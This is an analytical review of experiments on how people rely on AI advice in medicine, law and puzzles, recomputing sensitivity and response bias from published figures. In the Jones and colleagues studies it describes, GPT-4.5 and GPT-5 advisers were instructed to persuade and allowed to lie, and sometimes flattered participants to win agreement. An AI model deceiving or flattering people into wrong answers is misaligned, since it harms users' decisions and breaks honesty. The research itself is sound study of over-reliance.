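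A more serious problem is that the four physicians knew they were grading an AI. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians grade AI answers and doctors' replies without knowing which was which. On a scale from 3 to 9, they gave the AI answers an average of 8.1 and the doctors' replies 8.2. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, gave the AI answers 7.0 and the doctors' replies 8.1. Both panels gave the doctors' replies similar grades, so the first panel was probably not just stricter in general. It seems to have marked the AI answers down because they came from an AI, and some of the "low-accuracy" answers were probably better than their grade.

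The safer reading of this evidence is that people rated debatable answers nearly as highly as sound ones. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the research, goes further than the evidence allows when it describes participants as having a high tendency to follow "potentially harmful medical advice". The physicians graded how accurate, complete and definitive the answers were, but not how harmful. The participants were also not ill and only said what they would do.

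In the third experiment, participants read at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers to 4.55, compared with 4.10 under each of the other labels. For the low-accuracy answers, the label made no significant difference to trust, and participants' willingness to follow them averaged 3.69 under both the "doctor" and "AI" labels. There is no sign that the "AI" label made people more cautious about the low-accuracy answers, though with only about 33 readers per label, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

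### Legal advice with the source hidden and shown

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a similar comparison for law. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered all of them. Three lawyers also answered them all between them, each taking the questions in their own specialism. The lawyers did not see ChatGPT's answers or know how the researchers would use theirs, although one of the lawyers was on the research team.

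A total of 288 people living in the UK took part in three experiments. In the first two, each person read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half the people in the first experiment saw who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the version with the source hidden.

| Experiment | Lawyers' advice | ChatGPT's advice |
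|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 6.74 | 7.23 |
| First, source shown (50 people) | 7.30 | 7.42 |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 6.82 | 7.08 |

People who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice both times, by half a point and then by a quarter of a point. Among those who did know, the preference was too small to be statistically significant. They rated the lawyers' advice higher than the other group did, and ChatGPT's no lower. But the evidence that showing the source caused this difference is weak. The researchers calculated that the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if showing the source changes the preference as if it doesn't.

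Other researchers have found more resistance to AI. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less closely than a physician's. These results are compatible with those from experiments that hid the source. A label brings out people's opinions of AI, so someone who distrusts AI in principle can still prefer its writing when comparing unlabelled answers side by side.

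In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that each answer came from a lawyer or from a language model. Schneiders and colleagues summarised the results with a score from 0 to 1, which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from a lawyer gets a higher "lawyer" rating than one from ChatGPT, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and participants scored 0.59. On the usual assumptions, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. The score measures only whether people recognise the source, so someone who knew ChatGPT's style could score 1 without knowing any law.

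It is unclear why people preferred ChatGPT's advice. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 against 57 on Lix, a scale of reading difficulty based on sentence length and the share of long words. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. That would fit the theory of cue substitution, but the answers also differed in content, tone and structure. Lawyers rarely give advice in one paragraph, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage. They also tend to set out both sides of an argument, which makes an answer harder to act on.

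### Why a preference for AI advice is not over-reliance

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was wrong, so their results cannot show over-reliance. If ChatGPT's answers were as good as the lawyers', people who preferred the shorter version made a sensible choice.

In one of the questions, a homeowner was building a metal fence, and the council had refused planning permission and told them to use plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying to avoid possible fines. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height limits, and that those rules do not restrict its colour or material, unless the property is listed or lies in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right and no such exception applies, a homeowner who follows ChatGPT gives up a fence they were entitled to build, though ChatGPT's advice is sound if the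 house is in a conservation area. The homeowner didn't say whether an exception applied, and only the lawyer explained that it matters.

An answer can also get the law wrong and do little damage. Another person asked about a father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and described the offence as causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 covers disobeying the traffic order for a particular road. But ChatGPT and the lawyer both told the family to gather evidence of what had happened and see a solicitor.

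To measure over-reliance with these materials, the researchers would need independent lawyers to grade all 36 answers, then compare people's willingness to act on the sound and unsound ones. Even then, the ratings would measure only intentions. Court records of cases where people represent themselves provide firmer evidence, because they show what those people filed.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

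In both sets of experiments, participants read a finished answer to somebody else's question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had participants converse with an LLM themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. One scenario describes a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. The conditions listed for it include meningitis and bleeding around the brain.

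The 1,298 UK participants imagined themselves as the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based respectively on GPT-4o, Llama 3 (an openly available model from Meta) and Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the internet before answering). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced the choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

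When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies a rate between 40% and 50%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. In every group, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

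The scoring method probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so listing more conditions raised the chance of a match. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while a chatbot can easily list half a dozen. This cannot explain the whole gap, because much of the loss happened before users wrote their answers.

### Where the right answer was lost

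| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, from about 95% to 69% on average, came from the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario was based on gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which are details doctors are trained to ask about. Some users also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

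The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with correct suggestions and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number, neither of which would help a patient in Britain.

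Bean and colleagues also describe two users who sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the severe headache. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. They present this as a sign of inconsistency, but only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That detail is one of the main reasons a doctor would suspect a bleed, so the model may have responded to it appropriately. The better criticism is that GPT-4o didn't ask the first user how the headache started, as a doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would have done.

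The second loss was larger. Even when the model had named a relevant condition, about half of the users or more left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so the users' own judgement added very little. If users had kept a relevant condition every time a model named one, about twice as many would have answered correctly.

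### Three failures in one result

Many of the participants failed to use good advice, so these figures do not simply show that the public trusts chatbots too much. Users under-rely on the model when they read that the headache could be a bleed and do not mention it, and over-rely on it when they accept one of its wrong suggestions. A user who gets one right suggestion and one wrong one, and keeps only the wrong one, does both at once. General advice to trust chatbots more, or to trust them less, would not help that person, who has trouble telling which suggestion is right.

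The experiment cannot show how common each failure was. Participants gave no answer before they used the chatbot, so nobody can calculate how often they took up correct advice or resisted wrong advice. Some of the wrong conditions in their final answers may have been their own ideas. When a user never described the pain properly and the model never named the condition, the user had no correct advice to reject.

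In the transcripts, two users seem to have treated the model like a person, and one of them explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another, who had no medical training, held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestion. A third noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how many people would do the same. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend AI for medical questions, although they had done worse at naming the condition.

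The participants were not in pain or frightened, and they worked from a written description that mixed important and irrelevant details. Real patients know their symptoms better and have more reason to be careful, but they may also panic, or play down something they would rather not think about. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would change the results.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now well out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models.

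The closest work tests newer models without human users. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that this test resembled an exam, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that format and as messages like those a patient might write. They attribute the failures to the format.

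An exam is a poor imitation of a consultation, but a message written in the style of a patient is also an imitation. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people had, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Real users may also describe their symptoms in ways that mislead a model. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that ChatGPT Health was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned friends or relatives who did.

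Huazhong University of Science and Technology has finished a much larger trial with human users, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared AI with ordinary internet searches. The university does not appear to have published the results yet, and the trial predates the models of 2026.

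Better models could well reduce the first loss by asking about the details that patients leave out. The effect on the second is harder to predict. If a model named only the most likely condition, users would not have to choose among several, which they did badly, and more of them would probably accept the right answer. But when the model was wrong, they would see no alternative that might make them doubt it.

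## Experiments that control how often the AI is right

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the quality of the advice depended partly on what each user typed. When a user reached the wrong conclusion, the cause could have been poor advice, a hard case or both. The same problem arises whenever researchers study the mistakes an AI makes on its own. If the AI tends to fail on questions that people also find hard, many of those who receive wrong advice would have been wrong without it.

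Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance when the AI will be right. They randomly assign people to receive either the correct answer to a question or a planted error. Both groups answer the same question, so a consistent difference in their results must come from the advice. Comparing them with a third group that works without AI shows whether wrong advice does harm or merely fails to help.

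### The same puzzle with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave used this design to test their theory that AI acts as a third system of thought. Their three experiments and a small extra online sample cover 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

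Participants with AI had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people, who could consult the chatbot, solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A correct AI therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (Shaw and Nave report 15 in their summary). These figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. The published rates imply that people solved roughly 45% of those, about the same as the group with no chatbot, so nearly all of the gain and loss came from puzzles on which people consulted it.

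Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people felt about as sure of their answers when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

### What the 80% and 73% figures count

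Two figures are quoted for how often people accepted the faulty answers. In the first experiment, people followed 79.8% of the faulty answers once they had opened the chat. The same share was 73.2% in the pooled data from all three experiments and the extra sample, which include people who worked against the clock or for money. In the pooled data, people rejected the faulty answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

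Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives the 73.2% as how often people were willing to accept faulty reasoning, but doesn't mention that it covers only those who had opened the chat. Across all the puzzles in the first experiment for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people followed that answer about 42% of the time.

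Both figures also include mistakes that people would have made alone. The planted error was the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who opened the chat were similar, up to two-thirds of the people who followed the faulty answer would have been wrong anyway. The AI would still have led to at least 26 more wrong answers in every 100 consultations, a large effect but much smaller than 80%. The proportions could be different in medicine, because a patient who doesn't know the right dose of a drug would rarely arrive at a chatbot's wrong figure independently.

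### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot, and the time limit reduced accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Even with less time, people opened the chat slightly less often, and followed 72.3% of its faulty answers compared with 74.6% without the limit.

Time pressure hurt people more when they rejected the advice. In the pooled data, people under the time limit rejected a faulty answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, while in 13.8% they rejected it but got the puzzle wrong. Some may have sensed a mistake but not had time to work out the right answer, and others may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

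The chatbot was also most useful to people in a hurry. Under the time limit, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, more than double the rate on the puzzle without AI. They solved 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group had neither payment nor feedback. Payment with feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, again counting only puzzles for which people had opened the chat. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports this as a doubling.

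These people also followed correct advice slightly more often, in 92.2% of cases compared with 87.6%, so they had not just become warier of all advice. If following an answer counts as accepting it, their sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, which means they became much better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. Their response bias moved only from −1.0 to −0.8, so they still leaned heavily towards accepting advice.

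| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle without AI by 22 points (first column), which suggests that they helped by making people try harder and solve more of the puzzles themselves. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that a chatbot's answer of 10 cents is wrong. But faulty AI still left paid participants 19 points less accurate than they were without AI, compared with 12 points for unpaid ones. The first column has only one puzzle per person, so that difference may be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback removed the harm from bad advice.

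### Payment alone, and the option of not answering

Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their results can't show which one helped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied payment alone. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers wanted an adviser that failed, so they chose details that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Stronger models often answer most of these questions correctly.

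Among unpaid people, those who could not consult the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those who could got 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where people had none. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people with access to the AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, and those without rated theirs at 30.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With the AI available, payment raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17%, but paid participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, those who were paid did so less often.

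Participants could also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In one of the experiments that paid some participants, the unpaid ones declined 32% of the questions when they had no AI and 2% when they could consult it. Payment raised these figures to 41% and 8%. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries do. Admitting "I don't know" may lead a patient to call a pharmacist or a doctor, so a chatbot that always has an answer could do harm by making that call seem unnecessary. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce declining as much.

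### Advisers with a track record

People use the same chatbot repeatedly in ordinary life, so they could learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

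In the first three experiments, the researchers told the adviser, GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In each participant's first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback.

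| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched after adviser was always right | After it was right half the time | After it was never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure of (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person was sure of and right about (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
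| One the person was sure of and right about (third experiment) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to discount an adviser that was always wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who got none. The gap between 48% and 38% in the last row was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser.

Jones and colleagues present their results as evidence that people learn to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, but this trust also made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the third experiment, the adviser was wrong in the fifth conversation whatever its record. Among people whose adviser had always been right until then, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of. Among people whose adviser had always been wrong, 21% gave up a correct answer.

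Feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser. It also appears to have made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake, since only 38% gave in to the same adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues did not directly test the difference between the figures with and without feedback, but they found that the adviser's record mattered significantly more when people received feedback. Research on complacency would also predict this greater vulnerability to a good adviser's first mistake.

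### Noticing errors without distrusting the adviser

People without feedback sometimes noticed that the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had heard four false arguments were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

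In earlier, more encouraging research, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) found that people could come to trust some advisers more than others without feedback. Jones and colleagues explain that those people seemed to give more credit to advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if people's own answers are mostly right. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that participants got half of them wrong. Confident agreement would also be a poor clue for someone who uses a chatbot in a field they know little about.

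Even immediate feedback did not always stop people from following an unreliable adviser. In the first experiment, people gave the adviser that was always wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still switched to its answer on a question they were unsure of.

People also trusted the adviser from the start. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always right persuaded 80% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. The main change over time was that the other advisers lost influence as people saw them make mistakes.

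### Human advisers, true claims and flattery

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, which was not a significant difference.

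This does not mean that people would prefer a chatbot to a doctor, because the human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge of the questions. In about half of the conversations, they had to argue against their own first answer. When they were defending the truth, they still made false statements in 35% of conversations, including a claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants may have learned from the feedback that an adviser was right but still found the explanations unconvincing.

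One might hope that the truth is easier to defend, so that a wrong chatbot would tend to lose the argument. Jones and colleagues found that this depends on how sure people are. They pooled the conversations with AI in which the truth of its claim was independent of its record, and estimated how many people would switch:

| Person's confidence in first answer | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
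|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

These estimates cover how often people accept correct advice and how often they fail to resist wrong advice, so they also show how well people tell the two apart (their sensitivity). Sensitivity is close to zero when people are 50% confident in their own answer and about 0.5 when they are 90% confident. The people who most need advice are therefore the least able to tell whether it is right. High confidence isn't a reliable safeguard either, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, although the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

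People were also more likely to accept true answers than false ones in conversation, but not when the adviser sent only a one-line hint with no argument. Discussion may help people spot weak arguments. In the fourth experiment, the advantage for true answers was statistically significant with human advisers (65% for true answers against 33% for false ones) but not with the AI (78% against 63%), though there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the advantage differed between the two kinds of adviser.

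Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics that were associated with successful persuasion. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the AI adviser complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning in its first message, which would raise a 60% chance to 79%. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. Flattery is not essential, because GPT-5 used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

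People with a greater need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. The difference was about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale, which is small compared with the 46-point difference between an AI with a good record and one with a bad record when people got feedback. Shaw and Nave also found that people with a greater need for cognition or higher scores on an intelligence test more often rejected a faulty answer and solved the puzzle. People who trusted AI more did this less often.

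### What carries over to medicine and law

The results without feedback are probably more relevant to specialist advice, because people often don't learn promptly or clearly that medical or legal advice was wrong. For example, someone who writes a will with a chatbot's help may die before anyone discovers that it is invalid.

Better feedback might not solve the problem, because in real use most of it would show that a good chatbot was right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that outcome feedback tended to increase people's reliance on an AI over time, though a bad experience reduced it. Together with the 67% figure, this suggests that feedback on a reliable chatbot would leave people less prepared for its rare mistakes. They might still be better off overall, since they would also accept more of its correct advice.

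The effects of effort are harder to apply to specialist fields. People could find errors in the advice on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and on the mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, by thinking harder, but that may not work for a question about a drug or a statute. The film questions, and the questions that Jones and colleagues' participants were unsure of, are closer to what a lay person faces in a specialist field, and people readily followed bad advice on them.

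The instructions to persuade probably make some of the figures too high. Jones and colleagues told their AI advisers to build rapport and never change position, though the advisers still gave way in 8% of the conversations where they defended a falsehood. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and might correct a mistake when a user objects. In the third experiment, bare hints without feedback changed the minds of 16% to 19% of people, compared with 38% to 48% for conversations, so argument accounts for much of the effect. It doesn't explain all of it, because the wrong answers about films were real mistakes by a model that nobody had told to persuade anyone.

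The choice of participants is another limitation. Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one American university, who gained nothing by being right. The fourth recruited older adults online but always gave them feedback, so the results without feedback come only from students. A person facing surgery or a court case has much more reason to check the AI's advice.

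It is also unclear whether specialist knowledge would have helped. Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but the adviser persuaded them just as easily. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", however, so the result is weak evidence of how a physician would respond to a wrong answer in their own specialty.

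## Experiments on explanations, sources and tone

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that argued for its answer changed far more minds than one that gave only a hint. Chatbots nearly always give an argument, and they often add links, expressions of confidence and a friendly tone. Researchers have tested the effect of each feature on readers separately. The main question is whether a feature raises sensitivity or only shifts response bias.

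Most of these papers report how often people accepted right and wrong answers, but not sensitivity or response bias. We can calculate both from the acceptance rates with the formulas used earlier. Here H is the share of all right answers that people accepted, and F is the share of all wrong answers that they accepted. We don't separate answers by what people thought beforehand, because most participants did not give their own answer before seeing the advice.

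### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many current models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some chatbots show users the trace, and others show a summary. Either can look like a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers have found that traces do not always reflect what the model did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people judge AI answers they cannot check. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right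 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a short argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, or arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were in fact right. Because each person saw as many right answers as wrong ones, the acceptance rate for wrong answers follows from it:

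Wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the group with reasoning traces, that is 76.0% × 0.421 ÷ 0.579 = 55.3%.

| Shown with the answer | Precision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
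| Summary of trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations are the only kind that genuinely improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this. Sensitivity was about 0.57 with a reasoning trace and 0.54 with arguments for and against, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The two groups differed mainly in response bias. People who saw a trace accepted more answers of both kinds, while those who saw both sides leaned towards acceptance no more than people who saw only the answer. (Another table in the paper gives 75.0% and 54.0% for the trace, which leaves its sensitivity at 0.57.)

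Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but all five groups had limited knowledge.

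The groups are also too small for firm conclusions. With about 100 judgments of each kind per group, the margin of error on each sensitivity is roughly ±0.4, so even the gap between 0.19 and 0.57 could be due to chance.

If the acceptance rates are about right, the better format depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. People who see a trace would accept 55 of the wrong answers and reject 216 of the right ones, while people who see both sides would accept 47 and reject 291. Showing both sides therefore stops people from accepting about eight wrong answers but makes them reject 75 more right ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a drug dose, but probably not of most everyday questions.

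Before each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they could not most resemble a patient with a medical question. In this group, people given a trace judged 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 56.7% for those given arguments for and against and 46.7% for those given only the answer. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments for and against (64.0%, compared with 61.7% with a trace).

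### What an argument against an answer contains

One of the problems asked for an integral, and the AI's answer was right. The arguments against it were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or get a sign wrong in a later step and arrive at one of the other options. Nothing suggests that the AI had made these mistakes. The model that wrote the arguments had been told to give reasons for and against the answer, whether or not it was right.

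Such a list could help readers who can redo the calculation decide where to look, but other readers would learn only that errors are possible. A specific objection could be much more useful. If the search summary about pancreatic cancer had come with the counterargument that these patients struggle to keep weight on, readers would have had the fact they were missing. The experiment does not show how often a model would produce the relevant objection.

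Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, although a different model had written these afterwards, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People were therefore much more likely to accept an answer when they felt they understood the reasoning, even though that feeling was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

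### Explanations compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that varied both explanations and sources. The researchers asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). A fictional AI called Theta answered every question in one sentence and was right half the time. Depending on the question, the answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages.

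| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values.

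On these questions, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made them more inclined to agree. Adding sources raised sensitivity by about 0.5 when there was no explanation and by about 0.3 when there was one, and hardly changed response bias. Adding an explanation moved response bias about 0.25 towards acceptance with or without sources, but had no consistent effect on sensitivity, which rose a little without sources and fell slightly with them.

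Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time if it gave only its one-sentence answer, but 27.6% of the time if it added an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make the answer feel complete without helping people evaluate it.

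This differs from the maze experiments, where the highlighting made errors visible. Explanations in words can also expose errors, and three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers did so by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

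That is a real improvement, but about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The contradictions arose by accident in the AI-written text and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. In medicine, fewer readers would notice a contradiction, because they would often need to know the subject to see it.

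### Links that few people open

Sources can help people check an answer, but they can also make it look well researched to people who never open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants opened no links, and people opened at least one link for only about a quarter of the answers that had any.

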